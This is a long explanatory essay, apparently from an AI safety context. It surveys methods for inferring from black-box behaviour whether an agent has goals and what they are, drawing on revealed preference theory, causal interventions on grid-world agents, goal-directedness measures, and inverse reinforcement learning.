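Dietrich and List keep the options as the observer sees them and add an account of how the agent sees them. Their explanation of an agent's choices has two parts: a list, for each context, of the properties that motivate the agent there, and a single ranking of bundles of properties that applies in every context. Let P(x, K) be the set of all the properties that option x has in context K, and let M(K) be the set of properties that motivate the agent in K. The agent then perceives x as the bundle of properties that belong to both sets,

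P(x, K) ∩ M(K)

and chooses an option whose bundle ranks highest.

Context can enter in two ways. The agent may care about properties that depend on the context, such as being the last fruit of its kind, which Dietrich and List call context-relatedness. Or the context may change which properties the agent cares about, which they call context-variance. They illustrate the difference with four dinner guests:

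- Bonnie always takes the largest fruit.
- Pauline avoids the last fruit of any kind, and otherwise takes the largest.
- Coco will take any fruit, unless the smell of a chocolate-covered one makes him hungry. Then he takes the largest fruit available.
- William behaves like Pauline until he smells chocolate, and then behaves like Bonnie.

Suppose an observer offers each of them a basket with two small apples and a big banana, and then the same basket with a small chocolate-covered pear added:

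| Guest | Without the pear | With the pear | How context enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | banana | banana | not at all |
| Pauline | apple | apple | which fruits are polite depends on the basket |
| Coco | any fruit | banana | chocolate makes him care about size |
| William | apple | banana | in both ways |

One trial with each basket is enough to distinguish Bonnie, Pauline and William from one another, but not to identify Coco, who might happen to take the banana from the first basket, like Bonnie, or an apple, like William. The observer would have to keep offering the first basket until Coco had taken both kinds of fruit.

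To stop observers from inventing a new motive for every trial, Dietrich and List require that M(K) change only when some property of the context changes, such as whether it includes chocolate. The observer must also list the properties that might matter. A yoghurt buyer's list might include "low-fat" and "the cheapest on display", but probably not "has an even number of letters on its label". If the list includes properties as specific as "being this yoghurt in this context", the descriptions are again too fine, and the observer can explain any pattern of choices.

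Even with a sensible list, more than one explanation may fit. Suppose an agent always chooses the option closest to the average of those on offer. It might care about distance from the average in every context. Or it might care about distance from one fixed point in one context and a different fixed point in another, where each point happens to be the average of the options there. The first explanation involves context-relatedness and the second context-variance, but they imply the same moves. Dietrich and List suggest choosing the simpler explanation or using evidence other than choices, such as brain activity, but an observer of a black box does not have such evidence.

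### Changing one feature at a time

An observer who can intervene can test which properties matter instead of guessing. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) ran six case studies on small neural-network agents in simulated grid worlds. They treated the agents as black boxes, but their simulator let them reset a run, change its random seed or alter the world partway through.

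One case resembles the lamps over the doors. An agent walks up a T-shaped maze to collect a pill at the end of one of its two arms. The floor is grass or sand, and in the original mazes the type of floor always matches the side the pill is on. The researchers had trained agent A only on such mazes, and agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position. Both reached the pill almost every time. The researchers then randomly changed either the pill's position or the floor, and estimated these frequencies from 1,000 runs:

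| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Went to the pill in the original mazes | 99.6% and 98.7% | 99.6% and 99.6% |
| Went to the pill when its position no longer matched the floor | 53.6% and 47.3% | 99.6% and 99.6% |
| Went to the side that matched the floor when the floor no longer matched the pill | 99.6% and 98.7% | 51.5% and 49.7% |

The two figures in each cell are for the two positions of the pill or the two types of floor. Agent A was following the floor, so it found the pill only about half the time once the floor was unrelated to the pill's position.

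Because the researchers decided at random whether to move the pill, its new position was unrelated to anything else in the maze, including features that nobody had thought of. An observer therefore doesn't need a complete description of the context to find out whether a feature affects an agent's moves. Finding out what else affects them is harder. Déletang and colleagues note that the floor was easy to spot in their maze, but that an analyst can't generally count on this.

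The researchers also wanted to know whether an agent was using its memory. A tile at the start of a wide corridor shows which way to turn at the far end, but the agent can see only one square around itself, so the tile is soon out of sight. One agent had an internal memory and the other had none, yet both turned the right way in more than 97% of runs. The researchers then pushed each agent across to the opposite wall partway along the corridor. The agent with a memory still turned the right way in 99.6% of runs. The agent without one did so in 10.7% of runs after one type of tile and 0.4% after the other. It had been using the tile to choose which wall to follow, and then using the wall to decide which way to turn.

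Suppose both agents are standing at the left-hand wall, and the tile may have been either type. The two possible tile types give two different contexts for the agent with a memory, but only one for the other agent.

The remaining four cases involved different questions but similar methods:

- An agent that had trained with rewards only in the southern part of a room collected 98.6% of rewards there, but 23.0% when the researchers moved them to the north.
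- One agent fetched a key in 99.6% of runs even though the door was already open, while another did so in 51.3%.
- Two agents moved in step, and the researchers gathered evidence about which was the leader by forcing one to move and watching the other.
- After seeing an unfamiliar agent take a red reward in one room, they used data from agents with known preferences to estimate what it would have done in another. They put the probability that it would again have taken red at 99.2%.

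### Reflecting and rotating the task

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model received the whole current map at every step, so it did not need to remember anything.

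Arghal and colleagues generated 300 grids and made four altered versions of each by reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it (exchanging rows and columns), and swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes affects the length of the shortest route. The model's success rate and the accuracy of its moves did not differ statistically significantly between the original grids and any of the altered sets. They conclude that the model was responding to the structure of the task rather than to incidental features of particular grids.

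This may be weaker evidence than it looks. If the grid generator is as likely to produce a grid as its mirror image, a model that was better at moving left than right would do better on the original in some pairs and on the reflection in others, and the differences would cancel out over the 300 pairs. Comparing the model's moves square by square would detect such a bias better.

The model's behaviour did change when the grid contained a key but no door. It picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained how keys open doors.

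The researchers also trained a separate program to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one, so some of the model's mistakes may have come from representing the map inaccurately. However, the reconstructions were blurry, and the real map matched the model's moves better overall.

In a pilot version, the map hid distant squares until the agent came near them. The researchers supplied the full record of earlier moves and messages, but GPT-OSS-20B reasoned almost entirely about its current position. Both it and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, often retraced their steps or headed for dead ends they had already found. The record belongs in the context because the models could have used it, but an observer would have to vary it to find out whether they did.

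## When do moves show that an agent has a goal?

Once an observer has decided which differences between contexts matter, some logs of moves fit no ranking of the outcomes. Economists studying shoppers developed tests to identify such logs, and these tests also apply to robots.

### Choices that fit a ranking

Critics of early economics complained that utility was a private feeling that nobody could observe. As the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Is The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable?* explains, Paul Samuelson responded with the theory of revealed preference, which starts from choices. If someone takes the parcel when they could have had the charger, they reveal that they prefer the parcel. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that they then never take the charger when the parcel is available.

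Suppose an observer offers two robots a choice from each pair of three items:

| Items on offer | First robot takes | Second robot takes |
|---|---|---|
| parcel, charger | parcel | parcel |
| charger, lamp | charger | charger |
| parcel, lamp | parcel | lamp |

The first robot's choices fit the ranking parcel, charger, lamp. No ranking fits the second robot's choices, because a ranking would have to put the parcel above the charger, the charger above the lamp, and the lamp above the parcel. Yet the second robot satisfies the weak axiom, since it faced each pair only once and never reversed a choice. *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano, 2019) shows that choices like these still fit a looser explanation, with a separate "local" utility function for each pair.

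The generalised axiom rules out cycles of any length. If a chain of choices reveals that an agent likes A at least as much as B, B at least as much as C, and so on down to Z, then no choice may reveal that it strictly prefers Z to A. Marcel Richter proved in 1966 that, for an agent that takes one item from each menu, a ranking fits the choices if and only if they contain no cycles, whatever the menus.

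Passing the test means little if the test is easy. Six of the eight ways to choose from three pairs fit a ranking, so a robot that chooses at random passes 75% of the time. If the observer also offers all three items together, that falls to 25%. The second robot then fails even the weak axiom, because whichever item it takes from the three, it has already rejected that item in favour of one of the others. With ten items there are 45 pairs, and random choices fit a ranking about once in 9.7 million attempts.

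### Afriat's theorem

A shopper chooses among all the baskets they can afford. One basket is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. Suppose two shoppers each spend 10 euros a week on apples and loaves:

| | Apple | Loaf | First shopper buys | Second shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | €1 | €2 | 4 apples, 3 loaves | 2 apples, 4 loaves |
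| Week 2 | €2 | €1 | 3 apples, 4 loaves | 4 apples, 2 loaves |

The second shopper could have bought the week 2 basket for €8 in week 1, and the week 1 basket for €8 in week 2. Each basket is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates the axiom. For the first shopper, the other week's basket would have cost €11 each time, so those two purchases don't conflict.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits it. "Strictly increasing" means that more of any good is always better, and "fits" means that no affordable basket scored higher than the one the shopper bought. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a proof that shows how to build the function. Write xₜ for the basket bought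 in week *t* and pₜ for that week's prices. If the purchases satisfy the axiom, there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of weeks *s* and *t*,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ)

The utility of any basket x is then the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ) over all the weeks. For the first shopper we can set both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1. With *a* apples and *b* loaves, this gives

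U(a, b) = min(a + 2b, 2a + b) − 10

Both of the baskets the shopper bought score 0, and no basket they could afford in either week scores more.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that it is the only one or that the shopper uses anything like it to choose. The theorem also assumes that more is better, which rules out a constant utility function. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a constant function fits any list of purchases.

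### How consistent are people?

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 Dutch adults over the internet. Each person saw 25 randomly drawn budget lines on a graph, one at a time, and chose a position on each to divide points between two accounts. On a line running from 100 points in the first account to 50 in the second, for example, adding one point to the second account meant giving up two in the first. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of the two accounts at random, and the participant received €0.25 for each point in that account.

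The researchers scored each person by how far they had to shrink the budgets before the violations disappeared. The second shopper would score 0.8. If we count a basket as affordable only when it costs at most 80% of what the shopper spent, neither basket is strictly revealed preferred to the other. The average score was 0.881, so the budgets had to shrink by about 12%. In an earlier laboratory experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though those participants faced a harder test of 50 budget lines.

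A score one standard deviation higher for the person in charge of a household's finances was also associated with 15–19% more household wealth. The association held after the researchers controlled for income in earlier years. They interpret it as evidence of a general ability to make decisions, though the correlation could have other explanations.

But a perfect score doesn't show that someone is choosing sensibly. A person who always puts everything in the first account scores 1, because their choices maximise the number of points in that account. Often that account is the more expensive one, and putting everything in the other would have given the same chance of winning more money. Twenty-nine participants did almost exactly this.

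Choi and colleagues therefore ran a second test. The two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so someone who cared only about money had no reason to favour either. The researchers added a copy of every choice to the log with the accounts swapped, then recalculated the scores. The average fell to 0.733. Someone who always picks the first account now appears to contradict themselves, but only because the researchers assumed that nobody cares which account is which.

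Mazeika and colleagues gave language models a similar test in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked each model to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a random utility model to the answers. Larger models' choices fitted better and contained fewer cycles, which the researchers took as evidence that the models had developed value systems. Critics objected that this format forces an answer even from a model with no preference. Such a model might always pick the first outcome. The researchers asked each question in both orders, which would make a model that did this appear indifferent, but other features of the wording could still sway a model with no preference. An observer could check for this by rewording the question or adding "no preference" as a third answer.

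### A goal that fits anything

The mirror-image test limits what people are allowed to care about. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah shows what happens without any such limit. Take any deterministic policy and define a utility function over histories *h* and actions *a*:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

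The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. Every agent therefore maximises some utility function, even the robot with cyclic choices, which scores 1 for taking the lamp when the alternative is the parcel and 1 for taking the parcel when the alternative is the charger. Similarly, describing contexts too finely makes every agent look consistent.

Shah was replying to an argument that a superintelligent agent must have goals. The argument starts from the fact that an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money indefinitely. If it has the lamp, it will pay a little to swap it for the charger, pay again to swap the charger for the parcel, and pay a third time to get the lamp back. A superintelligent agent would presumably avoid such losses, so it should look to us as if it were maximising expected utility, and some people infer from this that it has goals.

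Shah's counterexamples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise a utility function of the kind just defined, and nobody can exploit them, yet neither seems to have a goal. Shah argues that such agents could still be intelligent, because an agent could understand very well how to change the world and never use that understanding to choose its actions. He agrees that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about what people choose to build. The conclusion that intelligent machines will have goals therefore has to rest on facts of that kind as well as on the mathematics.

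The claim that an agent has a goal could be false only if the observer says in advance which goals count. The robot with two doors faces four possible arrangements of the parcel and the charger, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible policies. If a goal may depend only on which items the robot ends up with, and there are no ties, only two preferences matter, one between both items and neither, and one between the parcel alone and the charger alone. Four policies fit such a goal. "Always go left" isn't one of them, because it gets the robot both items in one arrangement and neither in another. If a goal may also depend on which door the robot used, all 16 policies fit.

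The blogger Scott Alexander's blue-minimising robot makes the same choice harder. The robot moves around with a camera and fires a laser at anything blue, so it seems to want less blue in the world. If it does, then when we put it in front of a projector that casts a blue image in the air, it should destroy the projector or switch it off. Instead, it keeps firing at the image, because its program makes it fire wherever the camera registers enough blue. The goal "fire at things that look blue" would have fitted the results of this test and every other test of the same program, but it adds nothing to the rule "if it looks blue, fire".

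### Agents or devices?

In that case the observer could see that the rule was simpler. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this kind of judgement into a calculation. They list some goals and some mechanical rules, and use Bayes' theorem to work out which list better explains what a system did.

Their system is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and the contents of the square ahead. With four possible moves and six kinds of square, there are 24 combinations and 4²⁴ deterministic rules, about 280 trillion. The researchers don't need to examine these one by one. The first time a combination comes up, each move has probability 1/4. The move the triangle makes then has probability 2/5 the second time the combination comes up and, if the triangle keeps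 repeating it, 3/6 the third time and 4/7 the fourth.

On the agent hypothesis, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons. For each balloon, the researchers work out the best moves from every square, and assume that the triangle makes one of them except for occasional errors. They then average over the four balloons and over all possible error rates. The two hypotheses start with equal probability, so the final odds depend only on how probable each of them made the observed moves:

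- When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis won by more than 200 million to one.
- When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis won by about 940 to one.
- When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, the agent hypothesis still won, by about 98,000 to one. An inefficient journey can be better evidence of a goal than an efficient one if it is long and hard to explain by a simple rule.
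- When it moved at random for 100 steps, neither hypothesis predicted well, but the device hypothesis came out at 92%.

The last result shows that the probabilities are only relative. The calculation assumes that the triangle is either one of these devices or one of these agents, so 92% means only that the devices fit the moves less badly than the agents did.

The triangle also set off towards one balloon and then changed course for another. The hypothesis that it was a device explained this better than the hypothesis that it was an agent with one fixed goal. When the researchers allowed the goal to change occasionally, the agent hypothesis became much the better explanation. They had to limit how often the goal could change, since a goal that changed at every step would fit any path.

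A more general version would put every possible program on the list of devices and give shorter programs a higher probability. But a program that takes a goal and works out the best moves is itself a device. Any agent can therefore be redescribed as a device by adding the fixed length of that program to the description, which limits how strongly the moves can favour the agent hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. This can make everything look like an agent, so they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. They call their definition of agency relative, and the probabilities subjective, because different observers may reasonably choose different lists and penalties.

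### Scoring a goal by its predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score. This score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is how much a goal improves predictions of the agent's moves over random guessing.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. It can see which one, and it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Suppose the mouse's goal is to get the cheese. The researchers don't assume that it pursues this goal perfectly. For each level of success that the mouse could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the mouse. For a single decision, these policies follow the Boltzmann formula, and each level of success corresponds to a value of β. They then use whichever value predicts best, which here gives an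 80% chance of going to the cheese. The average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's moves is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random guess gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves, while a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because halving β gives the same predictions. A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 0.69, since β can be negative. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's record of reaching or avoiding the cheese is an accident.

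If the observer doesn't know the goal, they can try every utility function in some class and keep the highest score. Shah's objection applies again if the class includes utility functions over the agent's own moves, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore have the observer specify which variables the goal may concern, such as the squares where the mouse ends up. They note that we would learn little from scoring a language model against the text it produces, because that text consists of the model's own moves.

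The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. In one experiment, an agent had to reach the far corner of a grid without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. The researchers enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, and each time scored a policy that was optimal for the new target. The score for the true goal fell as the target grew, because more policies would have done well by chance. When the researchers searched for the best-scoring goal instead, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so the search returned "reach those squares" rather than the broader goal the policy was designed for. A goal can therefore score highly even if it is too narrow.

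MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about longer-term goals. Suppose the robot's moves affect whether the parcel reaches a customer next week only through where the parcel is tomorrow. Then the robot scores at least as high for tomorrow's location as for next week's delivery. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting a week, but a high score for tomorrow's location doesn't show that the robot cares about that location for its own sake.

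A more serious weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the score covers only the situations the agent actually gets into. For example, "get the coin" would have predicted the moves of Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun program very well on its training levels, although later tests ruled that goal out.

### Changing what the moves do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They criticise tests based only on what a system does, including the comparison of agents with devices, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water perfectly, but that isn't why it's there, and it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

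In their version of the mouse example, there is ice on the floor. The mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse can't see it. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3, so it should choose right. The experimenter can make left the better choice by putting the cheese there 90% of the time, or by making the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side 75% of the time. After giving the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, the experimenter checks whether it has switched to left. If it has, the cheese is probably a reason for its choice, because a mouse that only had a habit of going right would keep going right.

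The same method can separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. The mouse may adapt to changes in the ice because it cares where it ends up, or only because its position determines whether it gets cheese. The experimenter can test this by handing out cheese at random, regardless of the mouse's position. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

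We could test the blue-minimising robot by replacing its laser with a sprayer that paints things blue. A robot that wanted less blue in the world would stop firing once it learned what the sprayer did. This one would keep firing and make the world bluer.

By this definition a thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues take a similar view of reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer learns.

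This seems too strict for some trained policies. Suppose the robot with two doors reads a sign saying that the left door now leads to the right-hand room, and changes its choice accordingly. Its policy hasn't changed, because the sign is part of the context and the policy already included a response to it. The robot adapts to changes it can perceive, and an observer can test for that without retraining it.

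To prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals, Kenton and colleagues also assume that agents find the best response to every change. A real mouse that wanted cheese but had not noticed that the ice was worse would seem to be acting out of habit. The result also depends on which variables the observer includes. If the observer records the mouse's position but not the cheese, the procedure will identify the mouse's goal as being in a certain place.

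MacDermott and colleagues object that the procedure has to treat the rules of the environment, such as how slippery the ice is, as a special kind of variable, and that nothing determines which variables those are. Whether a situation contains an agent can then depend on how someone draws the diagram. They also prefer a measure with degrees to a yes-or-no answer. But they accept that their own score might do better if it took into account how the agent responds to interventions. To combine the two approaches, an observer could change what the moves do, wait for the agent to learn, and then measure how well the goal predicts its new moves.

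### Does a goal have to be inside the agent?

All three methods draw on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" is a strategy for predicting a system by treating it, in words that Orseau and colleagues quote, "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. The strategy is justified when it helps. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room at 20 degrees" is about as simple as "if it is colder than 20 degrees, turn on the heating". Orseau and colleagues add the example of the neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. The network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

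The AI safety researcher Adam Shimi argued in 2020 that goal-directedness depends on behaviour, not structure. On this view, if two systems would make the same moves in every context, either both have the goal or neither does. For example, a machine might choose every move by looking it up in a huge table that lists what the parcel-seeking robot would do in each context. The machine would fetch the parcel whenever the robot would, and anyone who had to predict it or guard against it could treat the two alike.

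Others think a goal has to be something inside the agent that helps produce its moves. They can say that the machine with the table has no goals about parcels, just as a train timetable has no goals about trains. Shah leans this way when he says that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed. The function would have to be fairly simple, so a list of everything the agent will ever do would not count.

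The best argument for looking inside an agent is that no observer ever sees its moves in every context, and two agents that have behaved identically so far may differ later. Someone who found the part of the CoinRun program that made it run to the right could have predicted what it would do when the coin was moved. For a similar reason, MacDermott and colleagues think research into the workings of neural networks could eventually do better than their own measure, though they consider behavioural methods more practical for now.

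Defenders of the behavioural view can accept all this. In their view, the inside of a system is evidence about what it would do in contexts that nobody has tried, and that behaviour makes it true that the system has a goal. The disagreement then affects only cases where all the behaviour is known, like the machine with the table, and an observer of a black box will never know all of its behaviour.

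Rajcic and Søgaard reject both accounts as objective measures. One of their arguments against looking inside is that different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned, but the program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights.

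That is a lot to conclude from this experiment, because the networks sorted points into two groups and had nothing to plan or pursue. One method of reading the weights may also fail where another would succeed. Arghal and colleagues, for instance, recovered a blurry but informative map from the internal activity of a language model.

A better argument of theirs is that what an agent is looking for can depend on its surroundings as well as its brain. A mouse might look for cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow. A complete description of its brain would then not mention cheese, and one would have to know which yellow things were nearby to say what the mouse was looking for.

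Rajcic and Søgaard object to behavioural measures because goals of different precision, such as wanting a particular piece of cheese or any cheese, often lead to the same moves. The measures also assume that a single agent acts in a world that doesn't react to it. If two mice are after the same cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and to interpret that move the observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do. The calculations quickly become unmanageable. They suggest putting agents into realistic simulations with other agents and watching what happens, without trying to measure their goals.

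The best reply is that a measurement can depend on a framework and still be right or wrong within it. Once an observer has fixed the variables, the permitted goals and the contexts, anyone who repeats the mouse calculation will get 0.19. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions behind them. Their opponents, in turn, have to accept that a score depends on the observer's choices as well as on the mouse.

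## Which contexts should the observer choose?

Once the observer has decided which goals to allow and which variables they may concern, the next step is to find out which of those goals the agent has, in as few trials as possible. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how to do this when the goal is a reward function with one number for each state the agent can be in, such as each square of a maze.

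The agent is assumed to understand its environment and always make the moves that bring it the most reward in the long run, with later rewards counting for less. The observer puts the agent in one environment after another and learns what it does in every state. The agent can see which state it is in, so each state is a separate context, and one experiment in a maze of 100 squares yields 100 moves.

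### Three rooms in a row

Take a robot in a row of three rooms, A, B and C. At each step it can stay put or move to a neighbouring room. It always goes from A to B and from B to C, and then stays in C. Let a, b and c be the rewards for each step it spends in those rooms, and suppose that every step of delay halves the value of a reward. Starting in C, the robot collects c + c/2 + c/4 and so on, which adds up to 2c. Starting in B it collects b + c, and starting in A it collects a + (b + c)/2. Its moves are the best available if starting in C is worth at least as much as starting in B, and starting in B at least as much as starting in A. These conditions simplify to

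b ≤ c and a ≤ (b + c)/2

Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for A, B and C satisfy the constraints, so the robot may care only about C. But rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1, which make B nearly as good as C, also satisfy them, and so do rewards of 0.4, 0 and 1, which make A better than B. Even rewards of 0, 0 and 0, which make all three equally good, satisfy them.

Ng and Russell derived the general form of these inequalities. For every move *a*,

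(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is the list of rewards, and γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. P_π contains the probabilities of getting from each state to each other state under the agent's policy, and P_a contains the corresponding probabilities for an agent that always makes move *a*. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state. The inequality therefore holds when the agent's own move leads to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those that move *a* leads to.

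A second environment adds its own inequalities, which can only reduce the set of reward functions that fit. Some environments reduce it more than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that one environment can leave rewards ambiguous even with unlimited feedback. It also describes a pair of environments in which one rules out every reward function the other does, and more.

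### Differences that no environment can reveal

Some of the ambiguity is only a matter of units. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states makes the same moves in every environment as one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this representational ambiguity and remove it by rescaling every reward function so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1.

A constant reward function is a special case because it fits any moves. An agent with one is indifferent to everything, so it could behave like an agent with any other goal. A method should therefore have to find the right reward function only when the agent's reward function isn't constant.

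Any remaining ambiguity is experimental, meaning that some environment would resolve it. Suppose two reward functions agree about the best and worst states, but one gives a third state 0.3 and the other gives it 0.6. The observer can offer an agent in that third state a choice between staying and a gamble with a 45% chance of the best state and a 55% chance of the worst. The agent gambles if the state is worth 0.3 and stays if it is worth 0.6.

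*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) illustrates the ambiguity of rewards with an agent that moves from A to B. The agent may like B, or it may dislike A. If A and B are the only places, these are the same goal after Amin and Singh's rescaling, which sets the reward to 0 for A and 1 for B. If there is a third place, C, they are different goals, because an agent that merely dislikes A is as happy in C as in B. The observer could tell them apart by giving the agent two one-way doors out of A, one to C that always opens and one to B that opens only half the time. An agent that dislikes A will take the door to C, while one that likes B will keep trying the door to B.

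### Moving the walls

In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, the agent takes the shortest route to a square called x from wherever it starts, and stays there. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, though less than x. Some of the shortest routes to x pass through y, so the agent can collect the extra reward without going further.

The observer then moves the walls. In a second maze, the agent's moves show that it values y. In a third, it goes to y instead of x whenever x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. Suppose each step of delay takes 20% off the value of a reward, as in Amin and Singh's later experiments, and the other squares are worth nothing. The seven extra steps to x then reduce its value to 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of what it would be at y's distance, so y must be worth at least 21% as much as x. Other distances would narrow the estimate further.

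### An observer who can build any environment

Amin and Singh next imagine an observer who can make any move lead anywhere, with any probability. The observer first finds the best and worst states. To compare two states, the observer gives the agent two moves in each, one that keeps it there and one that takes it to the other. With 100 states, one experiment can compare 50 pairs, which leaves 50 candidates for the best state. Further experiments leave 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1, so seven experiments find the best state and another seven find the worst.

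The observer then measures all the other states against these two. In each state, one move keeps the agent where it is and the other is a gamble between the best state and the worst, where it will stay for good. Suppose a state is worth 0.4. The search for its value begins like this:

| Chance of the best state | Agent's move | What the observer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | gambles | worth at most 0.5 |
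| 25% | stays | worth at least 0.25 |
| 37.5% | stays | worth at least 0.375 |
| 43.75% | gambles | worth at most 0.4375 |

Each gamble halves the range, so after seven the observer knows the value to within 0.01. The odds can differ from state to state, so the observer can measure all 98 remaining states in the same seven experiments. The total is 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 experiments.

For *d* states and an error of at most ε on the scale from 0 to 1, the number of experiments grows no faster than the logarithm of d/ε, written O(log(d/ε)). With a million states and the same accuracy, 47 experiments would be enough.

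These numbers are small partly because each experiment reveals a whole policy. An observer who could watch only one move at a time would need 834 comparisons and gambles for the 100 states. The observer can also reduce the total from 21 to 14 by searching for the worst state alongside the best one, since the losers of the first round must include a worst state.

Amin and Singh accept that few observers have anything like this power. They show that the ambiguity in a single environment comes from the choice of experiment, and that an observer with enough freedom can remove all of it except the choice of units.

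### Choosing from the mazes available

A more realistic observer can move the walls of a maze but can't make a step from one corner lead to the opposite corner. For this case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that chooses the environment guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. Suppose 12 candidates remain. In one maze, six would lead to one set of moves and six to another, so the observer is sure to rule out six. In a second maze, 11 would lead to one set of moves and the twelfth to another. The observer might rule out 11 there, but can count on ruling out only one, so the greedy rule picks the first maze.

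The greedy rule looks only one experiment ahead, but Amin and Singh prove that a cleverer plan can't do much better. They measure the set of remaining reward functions by its volume. If the best possible plan can guarantee a certain reduction in *n* experiments, the greedy rule guarantees that reduction, less at most 1% of the original volume, in about 4.6*n*. The proof relies on diminishing returns, since an experiment never rules out more reward functions later than it would have earlier.

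They tested the rule in simulation on grids of 10 by 10 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After each experiment, the program estimated the rewards, and the researchers recorded its largest error on any square:

| How the observer chose mazes | Largest error |
|---|---|
| One maze only, best result | above 5 |
| 25 mazes at random, better of two methods | 0.97 |
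| 16 mazes by the greedy rule | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes by the greedy rule | 0.27 |

An estimate that missed one of the smaller rewards altogether would have an error of 1, so an error of 0.97 is not much use for finding them. An error of 0.27 is small enough to distinguish a square worth 1 from one worth nothing. The random methods also seemed to have stopped improving by the end.

Even with the greedy rule, more than one reward function still fitted the observed moves, so the program had to choose among them. It favoured reward functions that made the observed moves clearly better than the alternatives and gave most squares little or no reward. This preference matched the true rewards, which were zero on 94 squares out of 100, and the errors might have been larger for an agent with more varied rewards.

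### When two environments are enough

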